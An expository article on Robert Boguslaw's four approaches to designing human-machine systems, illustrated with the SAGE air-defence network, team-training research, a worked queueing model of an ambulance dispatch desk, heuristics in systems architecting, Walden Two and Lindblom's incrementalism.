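# Robert Boguslaw's four approaches to system design

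## Robert Boguslaw and The New Utopians

In *The New Utopians* (1965), the American sociologist Robert Boguslaw distinguished four approaches to designing large systems of people and machines: formalist, heuristic, operating-unit and ad hoc. System design in this sense means deciding in advance how people, machines and procedures will work together for a purpose, as in an air-defence network or an airline's reservation service. Boguslaw's "new utopians" are the engineers, programmers and analysts who design these systems and thereby shape social life.

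The four approaches differ in where the designer starts. Formalist design starts from a model, explicit or implicit, of the system and its environment. Heuristic design starts from principles meant to guide action even where no model fits. Operating-unit design starts from people or machines that the designer has chosen or shaped to perform in known ways. Ad hoc design starts from the present situation and changes it step by step, without committing to a model, principles or units.

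Prentice-Hall published the 213-page book in its Spectrum series. A Spectrum paperback followed in 1968, and Irvington reissued the book in 1980. Shelly's review of *The New Utopians* (1965) appeared in the *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly*, a journal for the kind of planners the book discusses. The Society for the Study of Social Problems, an association of sociologists, gave the book the C. Wright Mills Award for 1965. A list of winners titled *C. Wright Mills Award* places it second, after David Matza's *Delinquency and Drift*.

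### A computer-based system around 1960

The outstanding example of a large computer-based system at the time was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which the US Air Force built to detect and intercept Soviet bombers. Its first centre went into service in 1958. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to regional direction centres. A very large computer in each centre combined the readings into tracks showing each aircraft's position, speed and heading, and displayed the tracks on screens. Operators compared them with filed flight plans, identified friendly aircraft, and guided interceptors toward any that might not be friendly.

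The system was only semi-automatic. The computer kept count of the aircraft and did the geometry, while people made the identifications and gave the orders. Written procedures coordinated the two, specifying which console covered which part of the sky, how long an unidentified track could wait before it went to a more senior officer, and who could send up a fighter. A programmer who changed what appeared on a screen therefore also changed somebody's job, and a new rule for the operators might require a new program.

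The organisation that wrote SAGE's programs had grown out of psychology. In August 1950 John Kennedy, a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, pointed to the need to study how human factors affect systems that combine people and machines. According to *The Story of SDD*, an in-house history (Marzocco, 1956), RAND set up a Systems Research Laboratory in May 1951, and fewer than half a dozen people worked there that autumn. Five years later its successor, the System Development Division, employed at least 800 people across the country, and the work had moved from the laboratory into the field. RAND then turned the division into a separate company, the System Development Corporation (SDC). According to *The System Builders*, an admiring history of the company (Baum, 1981), its 700 programmers in the mid-1950s outnumbered those of all its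 rivals combined, though it lost much of that lead over the following decade.

When Boguslaw wrote about system designers, their occupation was young and growing fast, and the study of human behaviour already had a place in it. His complaint must therefore have been about how designers considered people in their plans, rather than whether they considered them at all.

### Old utopias and new ones

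A classical utopia, such as Plato's *Republic* or Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), is a design for a whole society. Its author decides who will rule and how people will divide up the work and raise their children, then describes the society as if it were already functioning. A system designer does something similar on a smaller scale. Both plan an arrangement before anyone has to live in it and rely on the people inside to behave as the plan requires.

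The difference lies in their attitude to human beings. In a short account headed *Ultima Laputa*, in their book *Take Today*, the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan and Barrington Nevitt (1972) wrote that the new utopians "are concerned with non-people and with people substitutes." They plan with computer hardware, system procedures, functional analysis and heuristics, and their solutions increasingly call for fewer human beings in the machine system, with less responsibility for those who remain. This account is secondhand and hostile. McLuhan and Nevitt do not mark where Boguslaw's wording ends and their own begins. Their heading describes men as "Faceless Tentacles of Computers" and borrows the name of the flying island in *Gulliver's Travels* whose learned inhabitants are lost in abstraction.

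The account distinguishes the number of people in a system from the scope of their responsibility. A direction centre could keep all its operators and still reduce their responsibility, if an operator who used to judge whether a blip was a bomber now only confirmed the computer's classification. More could not have treated his Utopians that way, because his design was for their benefit and he had to say what they wanted and what made their lives good. A designer whose purpose is to stop bombers does not have to do this. Such a designer treats the operator as a part with a certain speed and error rate, and if a machine is faster and makes fewer errors, the stated purpose gives no reason to keep the operator.

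This is also where values and power come into what looks like technical work. One example is the rule on how long an unidentified track may wait before an officer sends up a fighter. A shorter wait catches more bombers but sends more fighters after airliners that have strayed off course. Engineers can measure how often the system misses a bomber or chases an airliner, but they can't measure which mistake is worse. Whoever sets the limit therefore makes a value judgement that the crews have to live under. If the limit is written into a program, an operator who disagrees with it may not know whom to argue with.

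A designer could fairly reply that anyone who drafts regulations has this kind of power, and that Air Force officers approved the specifications. The second point is weaker than it looks, because an officer who signs off a long technical document approves many choices without recognising them as choices. This matters less the more often events turn out as the designers expected, since a crew that meets only foreseen events needs little discretion.

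### Established and emergent situations

Boguslaw had already worked on the problem of unforeseen events with the psychologist Elias Porter. Their chapter "Team Functions and Training" came out in 1962 in *Psychological Principles in System Development*, a collection edited by the psychologist Robert Gagné. They distinguished established situations from emergent ones. A situation is established when designers can specify in advance the relevant conditions, the system's possible states, and the consequences of the possible actions, and emergent when they cannot specify at least some of these.

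Suppose a single track appears off the coast one night and matches no flight plan. The designers of the direction centre foresaw this. The operator checks with air traffic control, waits the prescribed number of minutes and passes the track to a senior officer, who sends up an interceptor. Now suppose forty such tracks appear within a few minutes and one of the radars stops working. The same procedure applies to each track, but the crew cannot carry it out forty times over and has no rule for choosing which tracks to let go. Nobody knows whether the radar has broken down or the enemy is jamming it, or what will happen if the few available fighters go north instead of south. The first event is established, but in the second the environment, the state of the system and the results of action are all uncertain.

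Dyer (1986) summarised Boguslaw and Porter's chapter in *Annotated Bibliography and State-of-the-Art Review of the Field of Team Training*, a survey for the US Army. She noted that any team may face situations ranging from established to emergent, but that designers tend to formally plan the team's functions only for the established ones. Boguslaw and Porter objected that much earlier research on teams had the same bias and studied only established functions. They wrote that when an overload or a sudden breakdown strikes a whole system, "representations of established functions do little to help" researchers who want to train teams for it.

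Their definition of a team follows from this worry. They called it a "relationship in which people generate and use work procedures" to deal with machines and with one another in pursuit of the system's objectives. The word "generate" is important because traditional training took the machines and procedures as given, and so could only improve how well the crew carried out fixed procedures. Boguslaw and Porter regarded that as training the components of a team rather than the team itself. They defined team training as any experience that changes a team's functions, organisation or performance. If the crew facing forty tracks agrees that one operator will stop identifying aircraft and only count them, that operator has abandoned a post according to the manual, but Boguslaw and Porter would say that the team has reorganised itself, as good training would have prepared it to do.

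Dyer listed five methods that the chapter gave for dealing with emergent situations:

- selecting and using a good manager
- selecting and using equipment and facilities
- formulating policy guides
- improving systems analysis and computer technology
- training the team

Several of these look like early relatives of the approaches in the 1965 book. Better analysis brings more of the world into a model, as a formalist would want. Policy guides are principles for cases that no model covers. Choosing a good manager or good equipment means relying on units with known qualities. The match is loose, and team training fits none of the four approaches well, but the resemblance suggests that the classification was concerned from early on with how to handle the unforeseen.

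According to the chapter, team trainers should not only teach each person an individual job but also orient the team to its goals, show members how they depend on each other, teach them to analyse errors and to sense when someone is overloaded, give them ways of adjusting, and have them practise emergent situations directly. In the case of the forty tracks, sensing overload comes first, because an operator who falls behind without saying so leaves the others acting on an outdated picture of the sky.

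L. T. Alexander and A. S. Cooperband of SDC extended the distinction in a 1965 memorandum on training for computerised air defence, which Dyer also summarised. They suggested that teams learn differently in the two kinds of situation. For established situations they proposed a stimulus-response model, in which a team learns to answer a given signal with the right action. For emergent situations they proposed an "organismic" model, in which a team has a store of plans, some given to it and some it devised itself. It tries out new plans and keeps some of them, learning about both the environment and methods of responding to it. The more either kind of learning carries over to a new situation, the better the team will do.

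If that is right, the two kinds of situation require different training. More than twenty years after Boguslaw and Porter's chapter, Dyer found that researchers had not really applied these theories to developing training programmes. She thought one obstacle may have been that nobody had a procedure for telling an emergent task from an established one. The crew faces the same difficulty on the night of the forty tracks. The tracks appear one at a time at first, and each early one looks like the event in the manual. By the time the crew can be sure that the situation is emergent, it has already committed some of its fighters under the established rule.

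Some evidence also counts against the chapter's hopes for training. In 1967 G. E. Briggs and W. A. Johnston reported on studies of team training for the Navy's combat information centres, the shipboard rooms where crews gather and act on radar and other reports. According to Dyer's account of their conclusions, they knew of no direct evidence that training a team together works better than training its members individually. They did find that teams can learn to cope with a rising load by reassigning functions, finding shortcuts and inventing new procedures, as long as the operating rules leave them room. But they called this flexibility a mixed blessing, because more rigid rules give better overall results in some unusual circumstances, including emergencies. Crews that had learned to talk freely under light pressure kept doing so when the pressure rose, and crews that had learned to communicate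 tersely under pressure stayed terse when it eased.

Boguslaw and Porter could have answered the first of these findings. If most experiments set teams established tasks, individual practice should do about as well as team training, because the benefit of training together should appear when the procedures fail. The finding about rigid rules is harder to answer. It means that an emergency does not by itself justify giving the crew more discretion, and that a rule worked out calmly beforehand can sometimes outperform the judgement of people under strain, even in circumstances its author did not foresee.

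## Designing from a model and designing from principles

The finding about rigid rules gives designers a reason to work out as much as they can beforehand. The formalist does this with a model. He or she chooses the variables that matter, states how they depend on one another, derives a design that serves the purpose, and tests it against the model before anyone builds it. The model may be explicit, such as a set of equations, or implicit, such as a planner's unstated assumption that calls for help come in evenly through the day.

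Part of the attraction is a fresh start. *On Inquiring Systems* (1962), published a few years before Boguslaw's book, notes that people inherit most of their systems, and that these are products of historical accident. It asks whether designers could use reason to build better ones if they were free to ignore what already exists, but concedes that nobody can throw away all the existing equipment. On paper, though, a designer can try out a transport or communication system that no one could afford to build from nothing.

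### Replicas and symbols

Some models are physical replicas. Engineers put small wooden aircraft in wind tunnels, for example. In the early 1950s, RAND's Systems Research Laboratory built a copy of an Air Force radar station and had crews work through simulated raids in it. Other models are symbolic and use equations, diagrams or computer programs to represent the parts of a system and their relations.

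A replica that includes people can behave in ways its builders never specified. The crews in the RAND laboratory, for example, coped with rising traffic partly by learning which tracks they could ignore. A symbolic model yields only the consequences of its assumptions, though these may still surprise its builder. But it is quicker and easier to use. Doubling the number of aircraft means changing one number in an equation, whereas the laboratory had to prepare another raid and run another session.

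### A dispatch desk as a queue

Suppose one dispatcher answers a district's emergency calls and sends out the ambulances. Calls arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of λ = 8 an hour. Most are short and a few are long, with an average of six minutes, so a dispatcher who never paused could handle μ = 10 an hour. Callers who find the dispatcher busy wait their turn. This is an M/M/1 queue, in which arrivals follow a Poisson process and call lengths follow an exponential distribution.

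The remaining variable is the number of calls in the system, counting the one in progress. Over a long period, the desk goes from two calls to three as often as it goes from three back to two, and likewise for every other pair of neighbouring numbers. It moves up at the rate λ and down at the rate μ, so the share of time with three calls is λ/μ, or 0.8, times the share with two. Since the shares add up to one, the desk is empty 20% of the time, has one call 16% of the time, two calls 12.8% of the time, and so on. The average is 4 calls.

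Under Little's law, a general result about queues, the average number in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each arrival spends there. With an average of 4 calls in the system and 8 arriving each hour, the mean time is half an hour. The general formula for this time is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the service rate and λ is the arrival rate, which here gives 1/(10 − 8) hours.

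The caller spends 24 of those 30 minutes waiting for an answer. The dispatcher is idle for twelve minutes in an average hour, but those minutes come when nobody is calling and can't be saved for later, so they aren't the spare capacity a manager would see in the timesheets. If calls rise 19%, to 9.5 an hour, the mean time quadruples to two hours. At 10 or more calls an hour, the queue never settles around an average length.

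The formalist can now compare designs.

| Design | Calls an hour | Mean time from first ring to end of call |
|---|---|---|
| One dispatcher | 8 | 30 minutes |
| One dispatcher | 9.5 | 2 hours |
| One dispatcher | 10 or more | no steady state |
| One dispatcher, working twice as fast | 8 | 5 minutes |
| Two dispatchers sharing one queue | 8 | about 7 minutes |

This is the approach at its best, because anyone who accepts the assumptions must accept the results, and the assumptions can be checked against the desk's log. According to the model, one caller in five gets straight through, and 13.5% of calls take more than an hour from first ring to finish. If the log differs, at least one stated assumption is wrong, and the designer has only a few to check. The model also shows that the uneven length of the calls causes half of the waiting. If every call took exactly six minutes, the mean wait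 for an answer would fall by half, to 12 minutes.

*Types of System Models*, an outline of modelling methods, classes queueing networks as "uninterpreted" models. They represent work as tokens moving through a network, serve mainly to estimate delays, and largely ignore what goes in and what comes out. A queueing model of the dispatch desk therefore represents a cardiac arrest and a sprained ankle by the same token. Its assumption that calls are independent fails when a coach overturns and twenty people ring about it at once. The model also stops when the dispatcher hangs up, so it doesn't distinguish an hour in which every ambulance is already out from any other hour.

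The calculation also doesn't determine what the desk is for. One fast dispatcher finishes the average call two minutes sooner than two dispatchers working at normal speed, but the two answer after a wait of about one minute instead of two. Somebody has to decide whether a quicker answer or a quicker end to the call matters more to a frightened caller.

### The charge of rigidity

A formal design can adjust itself to changes in load, although critics often call such designs rigid and say that they fit one expected world and break in any other. The dispatch model already treats the next call as unpredictable, and it can also include feedback. Suppose that a second dispatcher joins in as soon as there are four calls in the system and leaves when the number drops to three. At 8 calls an hour, the mean time falls from 30 minutes to about 12, and the second dispatcher works only a tenth of the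 time. At 12 calls an hour, which is more than a single dispatcher could handle, the mean time settles at about 15 minutes.

But the reply covers only uncertainty about the values of variables the designer has already chosen. If a storm brings down half the telephone lines, fewer calls get through, the queue shortens, and the feedback rule sends the second dispatcher back to the next room just when the district most needs help. More probability theory would not prevent this, because the designer used the number of calls to measure the number of emergencies and had no variable for the difference between them. A designer who thinks of that variable can add it, and a good formalist will keep adding variables after each failure, but the approach has no way to derive which one is still missing. The model is therefore strongest in established situations.

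Testing doesn't close this gap. Brook's *Systems Engineering Heuristics*, an article in an online handbook, repeats the maxim that "the only complete model of the system is the system itself." A year of logs from ordinary nights may confirm every prediction about those nights but give no evidence about the storm.

Designers can accept these criticisms and still use mathematics. The computer scientist Alan Dix uses formal notation because he finds it useful for abstraction. He objects to the narrower view that formalism means manipulating notation without regard to its meaning, because anyone who holds it gives up any claim to be dealing with "real people or real things." In 1999 the systems scientist John Warfield called it a bad assumption that quantitative formalisms almost always suffice for effective action, but he also wanted scholars to use more formal logic, with computers to help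 them. Both men object to modellers' habit of treating the model as enough, which is not part of the method itself.

### What a principle can do

The heuristic approach starts from principles, which differ from both rules and models. A rule specifies an action for a given condition, as in "send the nearest free ambulance," and gives no guidance when the condition doesn't hold. A model gives the consequences of an action. A principle states something to protect or pursue, such as "make sure that people who need help can reach it," and whoever applies it chooses the action.

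A principle can therefore guide action in a case nobody foresaw, as long as the person applying it can recognise what it is meant to protect. On the night of the storm, no rule covers the dead telephone lines, and the queueing model makes the night look calmer than it is. A dispatcher who holds to the principle sees that people cannot reach help and looks for another way to connect them. She might park ambulances at the fire stations and busy crossroads, and ask the police to pass on messages by radio.

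A heuristic in this sense is not guaranteed to work. The crossroads may turn out to be the wrong place, and the dispatcher cannot prove beforehand that it is the right one, in the way the formalist could prove the half-hour average.

### The General Problem Solver and satisficing

The best-known heuristic system of the period was the General Problem Solver, a computer program. Allen Newell, who had worked on RAND's radar-station experiments, wrote it from 1957 onwards with the programmer Cliff Shaw and the political scientist Herbert Simon. They wanted one method that would work on many kinds of problem, and they took it largely from watching people think aloud. In this method, which they called means-ends analysis, the program compares the present state with the goal, picks out an important difference, and looks up in a table which operations tend to reduce that kind of difference. If the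 chosen operation doesn't fit the present state, the program sets a subgoal of making it fit and applies the same method to that subgoal.

One of their examples came from symbolic logic. The program has to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R," using a fixed list of permitted steps. It finds that R is on the wrong side, and for this difference the table lists the step that swaps the two sides of an "and," which gives "(if not P, then Q) and R." The right side now matches, but the left has an "if" where the goal has an "or," so the program uses the step listed for that difference and rewrites "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q." Only the order of P and Q still differs, and another swap completes the proof. A program that tried every permitted step in every order would also find the proof, but on longer problems the number of sequences grows too fast for it ever to finish.

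Reducing differences is a good principle, but it sometimes misleads. In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. At one point the only way to continue is to bring two people back, and a solver that makes only trips that bring it closer to the goal will not make that one.

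The program also gives less support to the heuristic approach than its fame suggests. Its makers had to supply the possible states, the permitted steps and the table before it could begin. These specifications covered every case it could meet, and the task was difficult because there were so many cases. The heuristics shortened the search through them. Nobody has described the dispatcher's situation in the storm so completely, so the success of means-ends analysis in logic is weak evidence that principles will help her. The program does show that a formal system can contain heuristics, so the two approaches can be combined.

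Simon's other contribution applies more widely. In the 1950s he coined the word "satisficing" for accepting a solution that is good enough, even if further analysis could find a better one. The decision-maker sets a level of aspiration, examines the options one by one, and takes the first that reaches it. If none does, the decision-maker lowers the level.

Suppose a county wants an ambulance station from which crews can reach 90% of homes within ten minutes. It can survey five sites in turn, which would reach 84%, 91%, 88%, 96% and 93% of homes. A planner who satisfices stops at the second site because it meets the target. One who optimises pays for all five surveys and chooses the fourth. Which planner does better depends on the cost of the three extra surveys and the value of reaching another 5% of homes. The satisficing planner's result also depends on who set the target and on the order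 of the surveys, since the planner would have chosen the fourth site if it had been surveyed first.

### Conflict, interpretation and values

Principles can conflict when more than one applies. Suppose the dispatcher follows two, "help the person in greatest danger first" and "leave no district without an ambulance." A man in the town reports chest pains, and the only free ambulance is the one covering a remote valley. If she sends it, she breaks the second principle, and if she doesn't, she breaks the first. Neither principle includes a weight, as a formula would, for deciding between them.

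The first principle needs interpretation too. The dispatcher can't see the man, and someone who calmly describes a heart attack may seem in less danger than someone screaming about a broken wrist. Two experienced dispatchers could agree on the principle and send the ambulance to different addresses. Wirfs-Brock (2019), in *The Responsible Designer*, found a similar source of disagreement among software designers, who may cherish different heuristics, whether or not they can put them into words. Following the engineer Billy Koen, she distinguishes between heuristics for solving a problem, heuristics that guide the use of other heuristics, and heuristics that shape a designer's attitude to the work. A guide to using the principles would help the dispatcher unless it conflicted with another such guide.

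Principles can also favor some people over others. The second one protects people in the valley who have not called, at the expense of a man who has. Werner Ulrich developed critical systems heuristics in the 1980s to bring such choices into the open. In *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (i2insights, 2022), he argued that whatever people count as relevant to a problem is partial in two senses, because it covers only part of what they could consider and because it serves some parties better than others. The method consists largely of questions. Ulrich and Reynolds explain in *Critical Systems Heuristics* that it contrasts what is the case with what ought to be, and the people involved in a system with the people it affects. For the ambulance service, one would ask whose interests the rules for sending help now serve, whose they should serve, and whether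 anyone from the valley helped draft them.

The same questions apply to the queueing model, which serves the average caller. A principle's aim is at least written in words that the valley's residents can read and dispute, but they could easily miss that the model weights every call equally.

### Heuristics in systems architecting

Engineers later tried to turn the heuristic approach into a teachable discipline. *The Art of Systems Architecting* (Maier and Rechtin, 2000) distinguishes engineering from architecting. Engineering at its purest optimises a design for a goal that everyone understands, while architecting begins when neither the goals nor the means are clear. The architect works out with the client what the problem is while sketching possible solutions. Since there is no fixed goal to optimise for, the architect looks for a feasible pairing of problem and solution that satisfies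 the client, which is close to Simon's satisficing.

Their tools are heuristics, which they describe as abstractions of experience. Few architects work on more than two or three complex systems in a lifetime, so they need lessons from other people's systems. At the University of Southern California, over 200 graduate students collected these lessons, largely from the aerospace, electronics and software industries. Within six years, a list of about 100 had grown to nearly 1,000. The most popular was a warning not to assume that the original statement of the problem is the best one, or even the right one.

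Maier and Rechtin illustrate the heuristic with the F-16 fighter. The original requirement was high supersonic speed, which was difficult and expensive to achieve. Discussions with the aircraft's architect, Harry Hillaker, revealed that the speed was meant to let a pilot leave combat quickly. High acceleration would do that better, and it also made the aircraft more manoeuvrable. A formalist who took the requirement as given could have produced an excellent design for the wrong aircraft. The example is strong, but the heuristic only prompted the question, and the answer came from someone who knew about air combat.

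Maier and Rechtin admitted a heuristic only if it correlated with the success or failure of actual systems, applied outside the field it came from, took only a few minutes to explain, had a plainly foolish opposite, and carried a lesson that had stood the test of time. They threw out contradictory pairs of sayings such as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost." The remaining heuristics can still conflict. Two of their four most popular are to simplify and to keep options open for as long as possible, and nobody would recommend the opposite of either. Planned breaks in an aircraft's fuselage let a manufacturer lengthen it later but complicate the aircraft it builds today, so the two heuristics don't settle whether the designer should include them. One of the students wrote that the art lies in knowing beforehand which heuristics apply to the project at hand.

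Maier and Rechtin also offer a quick test for heuristics. An experienced listener who hears a good one will nod within seconds and tell a story that confirms it. This test looks unreliable because it measures whether the heuristic fits what such people already believe, and a group of aerospace engineers could all share the same mistaken belief. Maier and Rechtin themselves write that heuristics unavoidably reflect the cultures in which they arose.

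Designers who rely on experience can also fail to see a heuristic's limits. According to Brook, the builders of the early cathedrals used a few rules of thumb, such as putting 80% of the mass in the pillars, and left large safety margins without knowing how large they were. Many of their buildings still stand. When builders grew more ambitious and built higher, some roofs and towers collapsed, and the surviving builders made new rules based on the failures. They could not tell from the old rules where those rules would stop working, but with a model of the forces in the stone they could have seen the danger beforehand.

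Another complaint, which Maier himself made in a paper on heuristic methods, is that most heuristics describe a situation without prescribing what to do about it. An example is the principle of stretched systems, which Hoffman (2005) discusses among principles for designing complex systems that include people. It holds that such systems always run at the limit of their capacity, and that any improvement will increase the tempo and intensity of the work. This is a valuable warning for the ambulance desk, where the calculation for two dispatchers assumed that calls would stay at 8 an hour. A manager who sees them coping easily may give them the next district's calls too. The principle identifies a relation that the model left out, but it does not help the manager decide whether to refuse the extra work, hire a third dispatcher or accept longer waits. Hoffman warns against treating such principles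 as recipes that apply in the same way in every context.

Maier's remedy was to develop prescriptive heuristics step by step, as the designers replace abstract descriptions with more concrete ones. He tried this on the division of work between hardware and software and on a large scheme for intelligent vehicles and highways. Maier and Rechtin report that specific, prescriptive heuristics are the easiest for apprentices to use, and that general, descriptive ones demand the most experience. But the more exactly a heuristic prescribes an action, the more it resembles a rule and the fewer unforeseen cases it covers. For example, a beginner can follow "When four calls are in the system, bring in the second dispatcher" on the first day, but it doesn't help when the telephone lines are down.

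## Designing from given components and designing from the present situation

Operating-unit design starts from knowledge of what particular people and machines can do, just as a manager must know what a second dispatcher can do before following the rule "bring in the second dispatcher." The designer chooses or shapes these units, connects them so that each can use what the one before it produces, and accepts whatever system their abilities allow. If the system falls short, the designer can get better units or rearrange the old ones.

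A formalist who wants every call answered within a minute works out how fast the dispatcher must be. An operating-unit designer starts with dispatchers who handle ten calls an hour and a radio that reaches twelve miles, and works out what service they could provide. The radio's range then sets the limits of the ambulance district, regardless of the county boundary.

### People as components

A person and a machine can both be units because a designer can describe either by its inputs, outputs, speed and error rate. Berrisford's *Challenging architecture assumptions* treats both people who follow procedures and computers that run programs as general-purpose processors. Organisations hire or buy them as commodities, specify a few necessary qualities and take the rest for granted.

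In the 1940s the psychologist Kenneth Craik described a man in a control system as a chain of four parts. The senses take in information, a computing system responds to it in the light of experience, nerve endings and muscles amplify the response, and mechanical linkages turn it into visible work. An engineer could describe an automatic gun in the same way. Noble, in *Forces of Production*, quotes an Air Force colonel who called SAGE "a servomechanism spread over an area comparable to the whole American continent." A servomechanism is a device that corrects itself by feedback, as a thermostat does. On the colonel's description, the radar and the operator who identifies a track are both links in the feedback loop.

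Industrial engineers measured the human unit more finely. Frank Gilbreth, a follower of the efficiency expert Frederick Taylor, broke manual work down into basic motions such as reaching and grasping, and later systems gave each motion a standard time. Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a Marxist critique of modern management, gives figures from the most popular of these systems. Reaching twenty inches for an object whose position varies slightly takes 0.67 seconds, and focusing the eyes takes 0.26. A planner could therefore allow a dispatcher 0.93 seconds to look at a switch and reach for it. Braverman points out that such tables let managers calculate the motions, time and labour cost of a job before they had hired anyone, and perhaps before the workplace was built.

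Even for simple movements, the sum is only approximate, because real motions blend into one another and the tables ignore velocity and acceleration. Researchers later tried to record the whole movement by attaching a source of inaudible sound to a worker's body and tracking it with three microphones.

Better measurement of movement would still leave out much of what matters about a dispatcher. Suppose two dispatchers each take six minutes over a call and each make one mistake in a hundred, but one mistakenly sends ambulances to sprained ankles while the other leaves heart attack patients waiting. The designer could add a figure for the seriousness of mistakes, but the description would still omit things nobody thought to measure, such as a dispatcher's knowledge of which bridge floods in March. It would also omit how a day of six-minute emergencies affects the dispatcher, who, unlike a motor,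 has experiences.

Braverman regards the machine description as the working theory that one class uses to put another to work. But a short specification can also protect people, as the work of James Bright, one of Braverman's own sources, suggests. Bright, of Harvard Business School, studied thirteen advanced production systems in the 1950s and found that workers need more skill when they first get power tools, and less once the machines control themselves. He warned that employers who demanded more education and skill than a job required would hurt individuals as well as raise costs. With an exact account of what the dispatcher must do, an employer could hire a good candidate whom a diploma requirement would exclude.

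### Shaping the unit in Walden Two

When suitable people are scarce, a designer can try to produce them. *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes a community of about a thousand people that raises its children to have the dispositions communal life requires. Teachers give children of three or four lollipops dusted with powdered sugar, so that a single lick will show. The children may eat the lollipops later in the day if they haven't touched them. They learn to make the wait easier by hiding the lollipops and playing a game. Later exercises demand more patience.

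Frazier, the community's founder, tells visitors that a Mrs Nash, who was twelve when it began, is "a good example of the Walden Two product." He thinks that she could probably remember jealousy but that it plays no part in her life now. The community's institutions depend on such results. It needs few rules for handling envy or impatience because it expects its members to feel little of either. The novel is therefore a clear example of operating-unit design, although Boguslaw may not have used it as one.

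The novel is weak evidence that the method works, since Skinner invented the results. Real communities modeled on it, such as Twin Oaks in Virginia, began with adults who had grown up elsewhere, so at first they could select their members but not raise them. Skinner never tried to found such a community. According to Time's *Skinner's Utopia*, his wife Yvonne opposed the idea. "I wouldn't like it," she said. "I just like change and privacy." A designer could conclude either that she was an unsuitable unit for Walden Two or that its design doesn't suit people. Performance figures can't settle the question, because they measure only whether a person meets the specification.

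*Living in the Real World*, an article from the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI), raises another difficulty from within the field Skinner founded. It points out that his science dealt with individuals, whereas a community is a system of interacting parts. Teaching children to wait for a lollipop may not help them agree, as adults, on who should run the kitchen. False starts in experiments on the community itself also waste the residents' time and may harm them. The article favours testing solutions before introducing them.

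C. West Churchman, a philosopher who became a management scientist, had a more general objection. In *On Inquiring Systems* he considered the principle that nobody can properly design a component before estimating the desirable properties of the whole system. For Churchman the parts are not given, and the designer must decide what counts as a part and how to measure it. In his factory example, a new production schedule may work perfectly while everything else stays fixed, but do worse than the old one once the firm deploys its workers differently. He allowed that designers may treat parts as separate until that stops working and then redesign the system. This is a fair defence of the operating-unit approach, provided somebody keeps checking whether treating the parts as separate still works.

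### Reliability and repair

A designer who uses known units can calculate how reliable a system will be before paying for it. Suppose a call for help passes through a call-taker, a clerk who finds the address on a map, a radio and an ambulance crew, which do their parts correctly 99%, 98%, 97% and 99% of the time, respectively. If their failures are independent, the whole chain works 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 93.2% of the time. Halving the clerk's errors would raise this to 94.1%. Adding a second radio instead would raise it to 96.0%, because both radios would fail together only 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the time.

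Standard units are also easy to replace and reuse. When a dispatcher falls ill, another with the same training can take over, and another county can buy the same radio and run the same course. Dispatchers benefit too, because others can relieve them at the end of a shift.

The calculation assumes that the components fail independently, but the second radio may hang from the same mast as the first. Independence is even harder to achieve with people. A clerk who checks another clerk's work may look less carefully because the first has already looked.

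People also vary, learn and resist. The dispatcher's six minutes is an average over the whole shift, from the first hour to the last. The crews in RAND's simulated radar station learned which tracks to ignore, so figures from their first sessions would soon have been out of date. Dispatchers rewarded for calls per hour can raise their figure by hanging up sooner.

Designers often call such departures from the plan human error. Noble goes too far when he says engineers use the term for "all judgment and decisions made by those without power," since sending an ambulance to the wrong street is a mistake no matter who does it. In his more persuasive thought experiment, an engineer builds a machine for a friend's birthday and proudly tells her that an idiot could run it. She is offended, but a manufacturer would take the same remark as a recommendation, because he has the power to make other people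 do idiot's work. A seemingly technical specification of the human unit may therefore depend on who can give orders to whom.

The best reply to the complaint about variability is that the system depends on it. When a caller names a street that exists in two villages, the clerk asks which church is nearby. When the radio goes silent, the dispatcher telephones the ambulance station. Their job descriptions may not mention either action. Trade unions exploit this dependence on unwritten work when they call a work-to-rule. Their members do exactly what the written procedures require, and the service slows, sometimes almost to a halt.

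These repairs also distort the figures. If the county's log counts only the calls that finally went wrong, the radio's 97% includes failed messages that a dispatcher rescued by telephone. The radio's figure would then fall if the dispatcher were replaced by a machine that had the same speed and error rate but didn't make these repairs. Still, a manager can't allow only the useful kind of variation, because the freedom that lets a clerk ask about the church also lets the clerk guess.

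### Changing what exists

An ad hoc designer starts with the system as it stands, changes what is failing, watches the result and repeats. If crews lose time looking for farms, the county might put up numbered signs in one parish. If the crews then arrive sooner, it puts up signs in the next parish, and if they don't, it tries something else.

A careless manager also changes one thing at a time, but doesn't record how long the crews took before the signs went up. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a set of course notes, warns that working in increments is no excuse for sloppy analysis, and calls for measures and points of review. A designer also needs to be able to undo a change. Selling the only spare ambulance is a large step if the county can't afford to buy another, even if it is a small item in the budget.

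The best-known argument for working this way is *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), by the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. He imagined an official who must make policy on inflation. Under what Lindblom called the root method, the official lists every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits, the safety of small savings and the avoidance of a stock market crash, and works out how much of one is worth a given amount of another. He then lists all the possible policies, from abolishing prices and markets to removing every public control, uses theory to predict their results, and picks the best.

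Under the branch method, he aims to keep prices level, perhaps while also considering employment, and ignores most other values for now. He compares a few policies, most of them familiar from earlier disputes, and judges them by what similar small changes did in the past. He expects to succeed only partly and then to choose again.

Lindblom thought that officials mostly worked this way, and for good reasons. Nobody has the information or time to complete the root method on a complex problem. Officials also find it easier to choose between two actual policies than to rank values in the abstract. Two officials who could never agree whether jobs matter more than savings may still agree on which of two similar budgets they prefer. And small steps make errors less harmful. Earlier steps of the same size provide evidence about what the next one will do, each new step tests a prediction, and officials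 can correct a mistake before it grows.

Lindblom expected other agencies and interest groups to act as watchdogs for the values that an official ignores. He thought that many competing partial views could cover more considerations than one person could by trying to consider everything. This works less well for people without a watchdog, such as the residents of a remote valley who may never learn that the county is discussing its ambulances.

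The management writer Igor Ansoff reprinted Lindblom's article in a collection on business strategy, mainly to mock it, according to the economist John Kay. Decades later, Kay found that it was the only piece in the book that people still widely cited. Bendor's *Incrementalism dead yet flourishing* (2015) concludes that evidence on the limits of individual thinking and the effects of conflicting preferences has strengthened Lindblom's critique of comprehensive planning, but that the case for his alternative is more mixed. The critique doesn't establish the alternative, because even if nobody can compare every policy, the small step an official happens to think of may still be a bad one.

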